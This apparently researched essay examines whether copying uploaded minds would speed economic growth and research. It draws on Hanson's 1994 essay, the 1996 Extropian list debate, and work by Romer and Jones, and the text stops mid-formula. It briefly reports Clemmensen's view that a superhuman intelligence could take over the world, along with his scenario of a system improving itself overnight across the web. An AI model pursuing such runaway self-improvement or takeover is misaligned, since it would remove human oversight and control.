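# Brain uploading and economic growth: would cheap copies of trained minds speed up research?

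## What an upload is, and what makes an economy grow

An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that brain would. Neuroscientists call this whole brain emulation, and some economists shorten the name to "em". Philosophers ask whether such a model would be conscious and whether it would still be the same person. The economist Robin Hanson considered the economic effects in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He pointed out that anyone who can store a trained mind as data can also copy it, and that the copy needs no childhood or professional training before it starts work. The supply of chemists or engineers would then no longer depend on how many people are born and how long they study, and economies might grow much faster than they do now.

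### Moving a mind without understanding it

Hanson explained uploading by comparing it to porting, which means moving a program to a type of machine it wasn't written for. To port a program, a programmer has to know what each instruction in the original language does. She can then translate the program piece by piece, even if she doesn't know why the whole thing works and couldn't write it herself.

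To make an upload, in Hanson's account, researchers first learn how small units of brain tissue behave. A unit might be a synapse (the contact through which one nerve cell signals to another), a whole cell or a cluster of cells. For each type, the researchers need a rule for how its state changes with the signals it receives. They then take one brain apart, record every unit's present state and connections, and run the assembled model on a computer. If the rules are good enough, the model responds to inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain. Its makers may still know almost nothing about how the brain organises thought on a larger scale.

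Hanson expected good enough rules to exist, because ordinary physics is local and a brain's state survives small disturbances, but he granted that they might be hard to find. He thought a model that got an important detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, would probably go mad.

A model that only imitates a person's outputs is cheaper to make, but it does not count as an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can write convincingly in the diarist's style but will most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation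 would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for the economics because an employer pays a research chemist to work on problems that nobody has yet written about.

Nobody has uploaded a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain.

Here, a copy means a second running instance of an upload. An operator reads out the state of the first and writes it into another computer while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at that moment, then diverge as they have different experiences. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer. Her copy knows all the contract law she knows and can take a client the same day, although in his example the original keeps the job, the spouse and the paintings, and the copy has to find its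 own. The copy costs money to run, since it occupies a computer and uses power, but making it doesn't take the two decades or more ordinarily needed to produce a lawyer.

### Where growth comes from

Economists describe production as a function that turns inputs into output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) starts with the simplest version, which has two inputs, capital (machines, tools and buildings) and labour. Doubling both should double output, because a second factory built and staffed like the first should produce just as much. The economy is then larger, but people are no richer on average, because twice as many people share twice the output.

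More capital for each worker raises output per person, up to a point. A tailor with a sewing machine makes more shirts than one with a needle, but a second machine adds little and a tenth adds nothing. Trammell and Korinek explain that as long as capital and labour have to be used together in this way, the growth in output per person from adding capital slows to zero. Technology that makes each worker more effective can keep output per person growing indefinitely.

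*Endogenous Technological Change*, by the economist Paul Romer (1990), illustrates this with iron oxide. An hour of work in the United States produced ten times as much value in 1990 as it had a century earlier. The raw materials were the same, but people had found better instructions for combining them. A century earlier, the only way to get visual pleasure from iron oxide was to use it as a pigment. By 1990, manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape to make video recordings.

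Romer's own model has four inputs: capital, labour, human capital and technology. Labour here means only what a healthy body can supply, such as hand-eye coordination, and Romer measures it by counting people. Human capital is the accumulated effect of schooling and on-the-job training. Technology is the stock of designs and instructions. An economy can grow by adding to any of the four. An uploaded copy is capital, because someone has to build the computer, but it also supplies labour and human capital as soon as it runs.

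### Ideas that everyone can use, skills that one person has

Romer's main contribution was to specify how technology differs from the other inputs. Most goods are rival, meaning one person's use of them gets in the way of another's. Two people can't sit at the same sewing machine, for example. A design is nonrival, because any number of people can use it at the same time without wearing it out or waiting their turn. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about growth and artificial intelligence, Clancy and Besiroglu give the chain rule of calculus and the programming language Python as examples, and contrast them with a building, where each additional occupant leaves less room for the rest.

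Romer illustrated the consequence with a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles production without any more engineering, because both factories use the same design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would turn out three times the original amount of storage from twice the inputs. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it is why having more people thinking up designs can make everybody richer.

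Skills, unlike ideas, are tied to a human body. Romer's example is the ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places or work on many problems at once, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Each person has only so many years in which to learn, and the skill disappears when its owner dies, whereas a theorem or a blueprint remains.

In his blog post *Human Capital and Knowledge*, Romer describes human capital as a set of connections between the nerve cells of one brain. A carpenter who knows that a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle can lay out a square corner using only a measuring rod. To pass this on, she has to turn it into words and drawings. Printers can reproduce those cheaply, but each reader must then turn the text back into connections in his own head. Romer calls this a round trip, from skill to text to skill, and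 both legs are expensive. The engineers who first tried to write down everything an expert knows, in order to build it into a computer program, found the task far harder than they had expected. Schools and universities exist to help students with the return leg, from text to skill.

Copying an upload would skip the round trip. The file contains the connections (or a good enough model of them), including the skills the carpenter could never have put into words. Like a design, her skill would be expensive to produce the first time and then cheap to copy any number of times.

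An upload differs from a design in ways that matter for the argument about research. The stored skill becomes nonrival, but a running copy is as rival as any other worker, because it can do only one job at a time and needs a computer to run on. Copying also doesn't transfer a skill from one mind to another. A surgeon's file yields more copies of that surgeon, but a plumber who wants to learn surgery still has to study. Skills also become easier to steal when they are stored in a file. Romer remarks that nobody can get information out of his neurons against his will, short of torture, so a person's skills are about as safe from theft as property can be. Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies.

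### Doubling times

World product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. If it grows at a constant rate *g*, it doubles in a time

*T* = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / *g*.

Hanson gives two examples in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. At 4.3% a year, which he treats as the familiar rate, the formula gives a doubling time of 0.69 / 0.043, or 16 years. At 45% a year, it gives 0.69 / 0.45, or about a year and a half. The 45% is an instantaneous rate that compounds continuously, so the economy grows about 57% over twelve months. In the 16 years the slower economy takes to double once, the faster one doubles ten times and grows to more than a thousand times its original size.

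Hanson got both numbers from a model, and neither is a forecast. The first is for a world in which people do nearly all the work, and the second is for one in which machines, either uploads or artificial intelligences, have become cheap enough to replace them.

Growth in total output also differs from growth in output per person, and writers do not always say which they mean. Clancy, in his exchange with Besiroglu, says output per person grew by roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, which doubles it every 35 years. In Hanson's example, total output grows by 4.3% a year and population by 1.5%, so output per person grows by 2.8%.

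### Three meanings of "faster growth"

Total output and output per person grow at similar rates because human populations grow slowly. If factories could make minds, the two rates may differ enormously. The claim that uploads would speed up growth could therefore refer to total output, output per mind, or knowledge, and one can speed up without the others, as happens in Hanson's model.

Total output in that model grows ten times faster once machines take over the work, but output per mind falls. Investors keep adding minds as long as a new one earns back its cost, so wages fall with the price of computers, which Hanson assumes halves every two years. His figures imply that output per mind also halves every two years, while the number of minds doubles about every ten months. Humans in the model can still grow rich if they own a steady share of the capital. Knowledge advances no faster than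 before, because Hanson assumes that the machines change neither the 1% annual improvement in general technology nor the rate at which computers get cheaper. He chose these assumptions to keep his estimates conservative, but they mean that the 45% growth rate is not evidence that cheap minds would speed up discovery.

Discovery can also run ahead of output. Academic physicists understood electromagnetism long before private firms made video recorders out of it.

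Trammell and Korinek sort the economic literature on artificial intelligence along similar lines. In some models machines "self-replicate" by producing more of the things that do the work, and in others they "self-improve" by producing knowledge. In the September 2025 revision of their paper, they conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, and that automating research as well would accelerate growth further. Uploads fit the first description because every copy is another worker. They fit the second less easily than an artificial intelligence might, because people could copy a brain onto a computer without learning how to build a better one. Uploads would add to knowledge as people do, by working as researchers.

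Hanson assumed in 1994 that knowledge grows faster when there are more minds. Besiroglu argues the same using Romer's reasoning that more workers means more people producing ideas, and everyone can use every idea. Economists describe how the flow of ideas depends on the number of researchers with a formula called the research production function. The strength of this effect is an empirical matter, and it could turn out to be weak. If cheap copies of trained minds do speed up research, it could be because nobody has to train them, because they cost little to run, because they think faster than people do, or only because a bigger economy can afford more research.

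## Hanson's argument of 1994 and 1996

Hanson argued in two places that uploads would speed up growth, and he gave different reasons each time. *If Uploads Come First*, published in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, dealt mainly with how many uploads there would be and what they would earn. In the autumn of 1996, he tied copying to research in emails to people who expected computers to set off an explosion of intelligence. He wrote the article and the emails before he began his career as an economist. By 1994 he had spent nine years in artificial intelligence research, and he received his doctorate in social science from Caltech in 1997.

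### A population limited by factories and funds

Hanson began the essay by supposing that artificial intelligence would be so hard to design from scratch that computers as powerful as the brain would exist well before anyone could program them to think like a person. Human work would then stay valuable, because firms with fewer workers would produce substantially less, however good their tools. If people could instead own loyal artificial intelligences, he wrote, it would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as themselves, and there would be hardly any point in working.

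Under that condition an uploaded worker can earn a wage, so investors have a reason to pay for the scan, the computer and additional copies. Uploads differ from people most in that they can be copied. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, who averaged nine children per family for a century. If every child survives to have a family of the same size, and generations are 25 years apart, such a population doubles about every twelve years. Copies skip childhood and training, so the number of uploads can grow as fast as factories make computers and bodies, if someone provides the money.

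Wealth per person has risen over the last few centuries because output has grown faster than population. Hanson thought copying could reverse this. If the number of uploads grows faster than the wealth they produce, each upload has less, even as total wealth increases.

### The contract lawyer's wages

In his essay, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is indifferent to having a copy of herself for company. Someone offers to pay for one. The copy would have to live on its wages as a contract lawyer and the interest on any money it starts with, and she agrees if she thinks it would find that life worth living. If contract lawyers earn well above the minimum she would accept to live on, she agrees even if the copy starts out in debt. A lender can then pay for the computer and the body, and the copy repays the loan from its wages.

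She has the same reason to agree to the next copy and the one after that. Each copy takes on clients, which lowers the price of legal work, and she stops only when the income she expects from another copy falls to her minimum. Even if most uploaded lawyers refuse to be copied, a few willing ones are enough to push the wage down to about the lowest that any one of them will accept, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. The profession grows, and copies of one woman make up a large share of it, but many of the original contract lawyers lose their work.

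Hanson explained in a footnote that by "wage" he meant pay per unit of work, not per hour. An upload who drafts ten contracts in the time a human needs for one can charge a fifth as much for each and still earn twice as much a day. When wages in this sense fall, work gets cheaper for whoever buys it, including anyone who pays for research.

Hanson expected several things to slow the fall. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so programmers would face competition from them before janitors did. People learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, which would take time even for an upload who could read the textbooks quickly. While most colleagues were human, an upload would gain little by running much faster than they do. Hanson also thought that many copies of one mind might think too much alike to do well in creative trades, though he expected uniformity to help in contract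 law by making a reputation easier to build.

If nobody has yet uploaded an expert in a trade, a copy can borrow money to learn it and then be copied in turn. Hanson compared this to software, where most of the cost comes before the first sale. A family of copies would have to charge more than its running cost to recover the cost of training, and it might put one authority in charge of copying to control the price. Where such families succeeded, trained labour would continue to cost more than the price of hardware alone would suggest.

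Hanson thought wages would stop falling if almost no capable upload considered copies worth making at the going rate, or if poorer workers became so much less productive that they could no longer cover their costs. He didn't expect people's present preferences to keep wages from falling for long, because the uploads who accepted the lowest pay would make the most copies, and lenders would seek out people like them.

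### Lower wages and greater wealth

Total wealth can rise while wages fall because every copy produces something, even if it adds less than the one before. In another footnote, Hanson describes output as roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital, which economists write as

*Y* = *K*ᵃ *L*¹⁻ᵃ

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Take *a* to be one third, a common textbook value, and suppose that copying multiplies the number of workers by eight while other capital stays the same. Output rises by a factor of 8 to the power of two thirds, which is four. Four times the output from eight times the workers means that each worker earns half as much as before. The owners of capital still receive a third of the total, so their income quadruples.

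A person who used to get a third of her income from investments and two thirds from her job now has 4/3 + 1/3, or five thirds of her old income, although her wage has halved. Someone with no investments has half. (The example leaves out what the copies' computers cost.)

Hanson advised his readers to diversify their assets before uploads arrived by buying mutual funds and, if they could find a way, selling fractions of their future wages. He thought governments could make almost everyone better off by taxing uploads and copies and paying the proceeds to those who lost out. The tax would slow the growth of wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than in a world without uploads. He admitted that if every copy counted as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

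Nearly all of the essay is about population, wages and how values would evolve under this competition. Hanson says very little about research. He remarks, citing the economist Julian Simon, that knowledge seems to grow faster when the population is larger, and he lists mathematics among the trades an upload could practise with only crude fingers and eyes. He doesn't ask how much research the cheap workers would do. In 1994 his case for faster growth was mostly that more workers produce more goods.

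### September 1996: can intelligence feed on itself?

The Extropians were technological optimists who looked forward to long lives, machine intelligence and the settlement of space. Their magazine began in 1988 and their mailing list in 1991, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay about the movement. In April 1996, Dan Clemmensen, whose field was distributed computing, described several ways in which an event he called the singularity might come about, in *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996). That September, some members of the list discussed whether a superintelligence would bother to send probes to other stars. Clemmensen thought it would prefer to keep the matter at home and use it for computing.

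Clemmensen argued that people can't improve their own minds because they don't understand how thinking works, but they do understand computers. An intelligence that included a computer could design better hardware and software for itself, and the improved version could do so again. He expected this feedback to be rapid. He wrote that engineers were then doubling the capability of computers about every 18 months. If a machine that is twice as capable also designs its successor twice as fast, the 18-month doubling is followed by one of nine months and then one of four and a half, and all the doublings together take three years. Clemmensen gave no such timetable. Growth of this kind differs from exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

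Hanson (1996), in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, answered on 23 September that people also understand the basics of the world economy and can improve it, yet it doesn't explode. He argued that good changes are hard to find and usually bring only minor improvements. The same evening, Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, rejected the comparison. He wrote that engineers understood computers far better than anyone understood the economy, and that thirty years of steady doubling had shown that "big wins" were not hard to find. Computer companies already used their old machines to help design new ones, but he thought the companies were too loosely organised, and too little focused on improving themselves, to start a runaway.

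Hanson replied three hours later, agreeing that the doublings would probably continue but doubting that their pace depended much on the intelligence of the researchers. If it did, he argued, companies would pay a higher premium for researchers with high IQs. If it depended strongly on the number of researchers, companies would hire many more of them. He thought that good ideas were plentiful and that most of the expense was in the "grunge work" of trying them out. In his view, being clever helped a little in guessing which ideas would work, but the amount of trial work depended on how many computers the world bought. He added that groups had already tried to bootstrap themselves with their own tools and had done poorly, because progress comes from many small improvements across the whole economy.

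The next day Eugene Leitl (1996), writing from the University of Munich, sided with Clemmensen in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*. He argued that comparisons with the economy were useless because feedback loops in intelligence were unprecedented. A system could improve itself without fully understanding itself, for instance by letting programs evolve and keeping the best. Hanson answered that education was a precedent, because researchers learn more, teachers pass it on, and the next generation gets better at learning. Leitl conceded this on 27 September, but pointed out that the individual human mind had hardly changed in all that time. In the loop he envisioned, both the number of minds and the intelligence of each would increase over weeks or months.

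Hanson then suggested that people may be smart mainly because of what they know and how fast they think. If so, minds that could alter their own hardware would get one big jump in speed, then diminishing returns once they had found the easy improvements. Clemmensen replied that speed and knowledge were enough for his argument. Computers would give researchers more of both, and the smarter researchers would find out how to increase intelligence further.

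### The restatement of 29 September

Hanson (1996) started over the next day in *What is Intelligence?*, apologising for having been sloppy, especially in a post that another member, Peter McCluskey, had answered. He ended by asking McCluskey whether it was any clearer now.

Hanson named three obvious contributors to the intelligence of the world economy: the size of the population, the raw speed of human brains, and knowledge, including the kind that people can't put into words. Population and knowledge had long helped each other grow. A richer world supports more people and pays for more research and better tools, and people who know more are better at learning. He counted computers among the tools, and thought they had so far helped research about as much as cars and air conditioning.

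Hanson argued that uploading would make brains cheaper, faster and, most importantly, possible to copy. He considered the expense of educating each new mind "the big limit on our growth rate now". He wrote that human brains themselves were "pretty cheap", and that people who expected faster brains to speed up growth were mistaken about the cause. The big change would come from "lowering the cost of creating knowledge-filled brains". Copying would reduce the cost of labour and make research cheaper, so people should do more of it. He guessed that buyers would usually prefer many slow brains to a few fast ones.

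Clemmensen went through the post point by point that evening. He wanted to add the speed at which people can find and spread information to the list of contributors. He expected fast uploads to outperform numerous ones, because processors working in parallel spend much of their time exchanging results. He also thought uploading was considerably harder than other ways of connecting people to computers.

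Clemmensen's most direct objection was that filling brains with knowledge would stop mattering once every mind could look things up very quickly in a common store. When Hanson said he couldn't follow this, Clemmensen gave the web as an example. It then held about two terabytes, roughly as much as a good university library, but he could search all of it in moments, and he believed it did more for his intelligence than all the world's university libraries. The objection has some force for facts but much less for skills, since a reader still has to turn text into ability, and Hanson had expressly included knowledge that nobody has put into words.

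### October: the dispute over rates

For the next two weeks Hanson kept asking why a technology that augments intelligence should affect growth in some special way, when trains, radio and longer lives had also made people more productive. Clemmensen answered that a smarter being would use its intelligence to invent further aids to intelligence. He added that something as far above the average human as humans are above chimpanzees could take over the world. Hanson replied on 3 October that they had both agreed long ago that feedback exists, and that it accompanies all economic growth. He said they disagreed about the rate, and that he had heard a claim about this several times but no reasons to believe it. Clemmensen pointed out that computers were already improving far faster than any other technology on Hanson's list.

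On 4 October Hanson pointed out that various measures of the cost and speed of computers had improved at a roughly constant rate for four decades or more. Over that time the world economy had grown, the computer industry had doubled many times, and companies had hired many more researchers, who knew more than their predecessors and had far more computers to work with. None of this had visibly changed the rate. He allowed that the rate might be sensitive to such changes, but that designing better computers had been getting harder, which had just about cancelled their effect. He asked Clemmensen how much smarter researchers would have to be before the new effect set in.

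Clemmensen said the singularity would begin with the first being that had a computer as a substantial part of its intelligence. Hanson could not tell what that meant if a person using a computer, a well-informed group and an upload were all excluded. Clemmensen answered on 9 October that uploads did qualify, but that a large group was not much more intelligent than its most intelligent member. In the scenario he hoped for, a student links a decision-support program to a database of software knowledge at two in the morning, sets the system to improving itself, and is running it on the whole web by six.

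Clemmensen's remark about groups applies to uploads, since a thousand copies of a chemist are a group. The copies may well come up with no ideas that the chemist could not have had herself. Hanson's argument would still hold, because he thought most of the expense of research lay in trying ideas out, and a thousand chemists can try out more ideas than one can.

Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: What is Intelligence?*, joined the discussion the same day and sided with neither man. He wrote that feedback was real and already necessary, because nobody could design a new chip without the previous generation of computers. But he added that researchers solve the easiest problems first, so feedback might only maintain the present rate of progress.

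Later in the thread, on 11 October, Hanson called the student's night "very unrealistic" because half a century of computers and plenty of feedback had produced nothing close to it. Clemmensen suggested that the internet had not yet reached a critical mass, which Hanson dismissed as wishful thinking. Hanson had a fair point about the burden of proof, but steady growth up to 1996 could not rule out a threshold that nobody had yet reached.

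### The argument in five premises

Hanson never set his argument out as a list. Combined, the essay and the restatement of 29 September give the following.

1. Trained minds are the scarce input that limits growth.
2. Copying removes most of the cost of producing a trained mind.
3. Cheaper trained labour makes research cheaper.
4. When research is cheaper, people do more of it.
5. When people do more research, the economy grows faster.

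Hanson asserted the first premise without figures. The world has no shortage of people, and he took the expensive part of a skilled worker to be the training that schools, universities and employers provide. The second premise follows from what an upload is, but each copy still has its own running cost and a share of the cost of the scanning and the original training.

The example of the contract lawyer supports the third premise. Her wage falls because nobody has to wait for new lawyers to grow up, and the wages of chemists and engineers would fall for the same reason. But Hanson's reservation that families of copies think alike applies to research more than to almost any other work, so a laboratory with a thousand copies of one chemist might also need to hire other chemists.

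How much more research people would do depends on what else they have to pay for. If salaries make up half the cost of a project, using unpaid researchers would only halve the cost. The essay's second argument for the same result doesn't depend on the price of research. More workers produce more, and people in a larger economy buy more computers and medicines and can pay for more work on improving them. Both arguments end with the fifth premise, and Hanson's emails about the computer industry cast doubt on it.

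### More researchers, the same rate of progress

Hanson used the history of chips against Clemmensen but didn't mention that it also counted against his own argument. If computer companies hired many more researchers and their products improved no faster, it isn't obvious why a large supply of cheap copied researchers should make a difference.

Hanson's emails are not quite consistent. In September he linked progress to the size of the computer market, because a bigger market pays for more researchers, who try more ideas. In October he observed that the industry had doubled many times with no visible effect on the rate of progress. Both can be true only if something offset the effect of the additional research, and Hanson himself suggested a possible cause, that the design problem was getting harder. If so, the additional researchers were useful, since progress would have slowed without them.

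As a hypothetical example, suppose each doubling of computer performance takes 50% more research than the one before. The industry then has to enlarge its research staff by half every 18 months to keep the doublings 18 months apart. Now suppose cheap copies increase the staff tenfold, the larger staff does ten times the work, and its size then stays constant. The next doubling takes 1.8 months, the one after it 2.7, and the sixth about 14. These six doublings take about three years instead of nine. The seventh takes more than 20 months, and from then on progress is slower than it was before the copies arrived.

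If the staff instead doubles every year, performance settles into doubling about every seven months. On these assumptions, a single fall in the price of researchers produces a burst of progress, but a lasting increase in the growth rate requires a research workforce that keeps growing faster than before. Human populations can't supply that for long. Uploads might, because their number depends on how fast factories can build computers. The 1994 population argument therefore gives the claim about research more support than Hanson made explicit in 1996.

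Hanson could also have replied that chips are only one product, while copying would make skilled work cheaper in every industry at once, including the trial work that he considered the main expense. He also held that the small improvements take long preparation. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, quotes a later message to the list in which Hanson says that progress in artificial intelligence depends on "lots of little insights which require years of reading and experience to accumulate". A company that wants another such researcher must ordinarily wait those years or outbid a rival for someone who already has the experience. If it could copy a researcher, it would not have to do either. The long preparation explains why trained researchers in particular would be scarce, but not how much faster knowledge would grow if they weren't.

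Hanson reasoned that companies would employ many more researchers if the number of researchers mattered greatly. This is the weakest part of his argument. A company hires researchers for the profit it can make from their discoveries. Because designs are nonrival, competitors can often use the same discoveries, so a company may stop hiring well before further researchers stop being worth their cost to the economy as a whole. The steady rate over four decades is better evidence, but Hanson cited no count of researchers to go with it, and the question can't be settled without such counts.

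### "Just a faster growth rate"

Hanson had already stated his conclusion at the end of his second post of 23 September, and he did not change it later in the thread. He expected uploads and artificial intelligences to improve their own hardware and software, and to raise the productivity of mental work faster than anyone had before. But he did not think this implied "a flash of super-accelerating growth - just a faster growth rate".

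Hanson also gave no figure for the growth rate, and a steady rate can still be very high. Finney put the improvement in computer performance at 30 or 40% a year, somewhat slower than a doubling every 18 months, and imagined the whole economy growing at that pace. People would become twice as rich every couple of years, and ten years would bring as much change as centuries do now. Hanson thought this was possible in theory but unlikely before uploads or artificial intelligence, because the cost that falls most slowly tends to set the pace of growth.

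Such an economy might not seem fast to the uploads themselves. Hanson remarked that if brains sped up in step with growth, life might feel much as it does today, and Clemmensen agreed that this was likely. In Hanson's later growth model, the machine economy doubles about every year and a half. An upload running at ten times human speed would experience that as about fifteen years, close to the sixteen-year doubling time the model gives for an economy where people do the work.

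## The cost of filling a mind with knowledge

Hanson's 1996 argument starts from the claim that the cost of educating new minds limits growth more than anything else does. An example with invented figures shows that tuition is only part of that cost.

Suppose a chemist studies for eight years after leaving school, and teaching her costs $40,000 a year, whoever pays. That comes to $320,000. She could have earned $50,000 a year by working instead, so the economy also loses $400,000 worth of her work, which economists call forgone earnings. She still has a lot to learn from colleagues in her first job. If for four years she produces $70,000 a year less than an experienced chemist, that adds $280,000. Her training then costs $1 million, not counting her upbringing.

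Filling her mind with knowledge also takes time. She becomes fully competent at thirty, twelve years after she leaves school.

Some of the learning takes much longer than four years. The Bulwark's *The Labor Market Needs the 'Soft' Skills Older Workers Have* describes research by the economist David Deming, who finds that people now reach their peak earning years considerably later than they did five decades ago. He attributes this to a shift from routine tasks to work that depends on reasoning and decision-making. Managers and people in related occupations earned 15% of the nation's wages in 1960 and 32% in 2018. Pay can rise with seniority as well as skill, but if most of the rise reflects skill, a copy of someone's mind made at fifty contains decades of learning that school didn't provide.

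Hanson wrote in 1994 that most wealth takes the form of people's ability to work. That would make trained minds valuable, but it wouldn't show that their cost limits growth, since having a lot of something doesn't imply a shortage of it. Evidence that training hinders discovery would be better support, and the economist Benjamin Jones looked for it.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, pointed out that inventors must learn what is already known before they can add to it, and that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. They can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, in which case they need colleagues who know the rest.

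Jones tested this on the records of 2.9 million patents that the United States granted between 1963 and 1999. The records from 1975 onwards name the inventors, so he could follow a person from one patent to the next. They don't give ages, so he had a program look up 224,152 inventors by name and postcode on a website of American birthdays, and it found a single match for 56,281 of them.

All three trends he expected appeared in the data. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade among people who got theirs between the ages of 25 and 35. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and it rose in all 36 technical fields. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields between patents.

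Jones also compared fields. To measure how much earlier knowledge a patent built on, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back to 1975. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, and the solo inventors who held them changed fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for patents on amusement devices.

Age did not follow the same pattern. In 31 of the 36 fields, inventors got their first patent at 29 on average, whether they worked on furniture or on nuclear technology. Jones called this surprising and explained it by the way people choose careers. If drugs took five more years of study than furniture and paid no better, students would choose furniture. People therefore study for about as long in every field, and in the deeper ones they learn a smaller part of the whole. His model gives the cost of an inventor's education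 as

*E* = (*b* × *D*)^ε

where *D* is the depth of knowledge in the field, *b* is the breadth of it that she learns, and ε is a positive number. When *D* doubles, she can keep her costs the same only by halving *b*. If four people could once cover the field between them, it now takes eight.

The evidence for narrower specialisation and larger teams is stronger than the evidence for longer training. The inventors whose ages Jones found were not a random sample, and among those who began inventing after 35, the starting age did not rise. Even the trend in team size could have other causes, such as cheaper travel and communication, although these wouldn't explain why teams are larger in fields where there is more to know.

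*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) also studied Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, and found that they were productive over a shrinking part of their lives. According to its abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2011), the average age at which they produced their great achievements rose by six years over the twentieth century. Innovators became much less productive when young as the age at which they finished their doctorates rose, and they didn't make up for the late start by producing more after early middle age.

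If scientists used to start at 24 and now start at 30, and they work until 70, their careers have shrunk from 46 years to 40. Giving every scientist those six years back would add only 15% to the time the world's scientists spend on research. So if the burden of knowledge seriously limits research, most of the harm must come from scientists having narrower expertise.

Jones illustrates the narrowness of expertise with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to a historian Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. A company that could copy Faggin would have had as many chip designers as its computers could run. But each copy would have known only what Faggin knew, and would have needed someone like Hoff to work with. One remedy, which Hanson suggested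 in 1994, is to copy whole teams of people who work well together.

Jones also uses the burden of knowledge to explain why the number of researchers grew so much in the twentieth century while productivity grew no faster. An older explanation, which economists call "fishing out", is that researchers find the easy ideas first. In Jones's model the two have similar effects on growth, so economists can't distinguish them using growth statistics alone. But they have different implications for uploads. If discovery has become harder because there is more to learn, copying people who have already learned it helps directly. If the remaining ideas are harder to find however much a researcher knows, copying only provides more people to look for them.

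### A million dollars shared among a thousand copies

Suppose the chemist works 80,000 hours over her career, or 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Her $1 million of training adds $12.50 to the cost of each hour. If 1,000 copies share the cost of that training and each works as many hours as she does, the training adds $1,000 per copy, or about a cent an hour.

If a company pays a chemist $75 an hour, removing the $12.50 that covers her training would make her a sixth cheaper. Interest makes the saving larger, because someone pays for the training long before it earns anything. Paying off $1 million over 40 years at 5% interest takes about $58,000 a year, or $29 for each working hour, which is nearly two fifths of her pay. Research would become noticeably cheaper without that expense, but it would become cheap only if a copy also cost much less to keep than a person does.

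Copying also saves the years people spend in training. Someone who trains until 30 and works until 70 spends four sevenths of those 70 years working. A copy can work from its first day, so the same number of minds would do up to 1.75 times as much work. Teachers would also be free to do other work. But an economy could make this gain only once.

The delay matters more if the economy is to grow much faster than it does now. A university that admits 1,000 students a year produces 1,000 graduates a year whether the course lasts four years or twelve, though the longer course costs more. But when the number of trained people has to grow, each entering class must be large enough for the economy its members will join when they finish. With 12 years of training and growth of 4.3% a year, the entering class has to be about two thirds larger than the graduating class. In Hanson's model of a machine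 economy, where growth of 45% a year compounds continuously, output doubles nearly eight times in those 12 years, so the entering class has to be more than 200 times larger, which is more students than any human population could supply.

The time it takes to train people does little to slow an economy growing at today's rate, but an economy that still depended on them could not grow ten times as fast. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) gave a version of his premise that fits this better than his 1996 version. He said that factories can make machines very fast but nobody can make people very fast, and that a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one with 500. He treated the slow supply of workers as the limit and hardly mentioned the cost of their education.

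Copying can also relieve the shortage of people who are far better at their work than others with the same training. No amount of spending on universities reliably produces more of them. Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that even with ten billion people available to scan, most uploads would be copies of the few hundred most productive. In *The Age of Em*, his book on a society of uploads, Hanson (2016) expects most wages to go to the copies of about 1,000 people, whom he compares to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

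For research, this could easily outweigh the saving on training. If the best chemist in a field gets five times as much done in an hour as the average one, a laboratory staffed by her copies gets five times as much work from each computer, provided there is enough for them to do and they don't all have the same ideas. Removing the whole cost of the average chemist's training, even with interest, wouldn't reduce the price of research by nearly as much. Hanson's phrase about knowledge-filled brains therefore understates the benefit of copying, because it leaves out the choice of whom to copy.

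### Train once, deploy many

Spending much more on an education becomes worthwhile when many copies share its cost. *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) works out what this means for artificial intelligence. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, a scale of effort nobody could justify for one human student, while a single running copy needs only a few dozen chips.

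The argument in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, as the research group published it, has two steps. Let *T* be the amount of computing that goes into training a model, *I* the amount that goes into running it, and *f*(*T*, *I*) the output. Running twice as many copies of the same model gives twice the output, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I* for some function *g*. Developers can also save computing at one stage by spending more at the other. They can train a small model for longer, for example, and it will then do the work of a larger one that costs more to run. If cutting the training by a factor of *x* means that the developer needs *x*ᶜ times as much computing to run the model, then

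*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*ᶜ).

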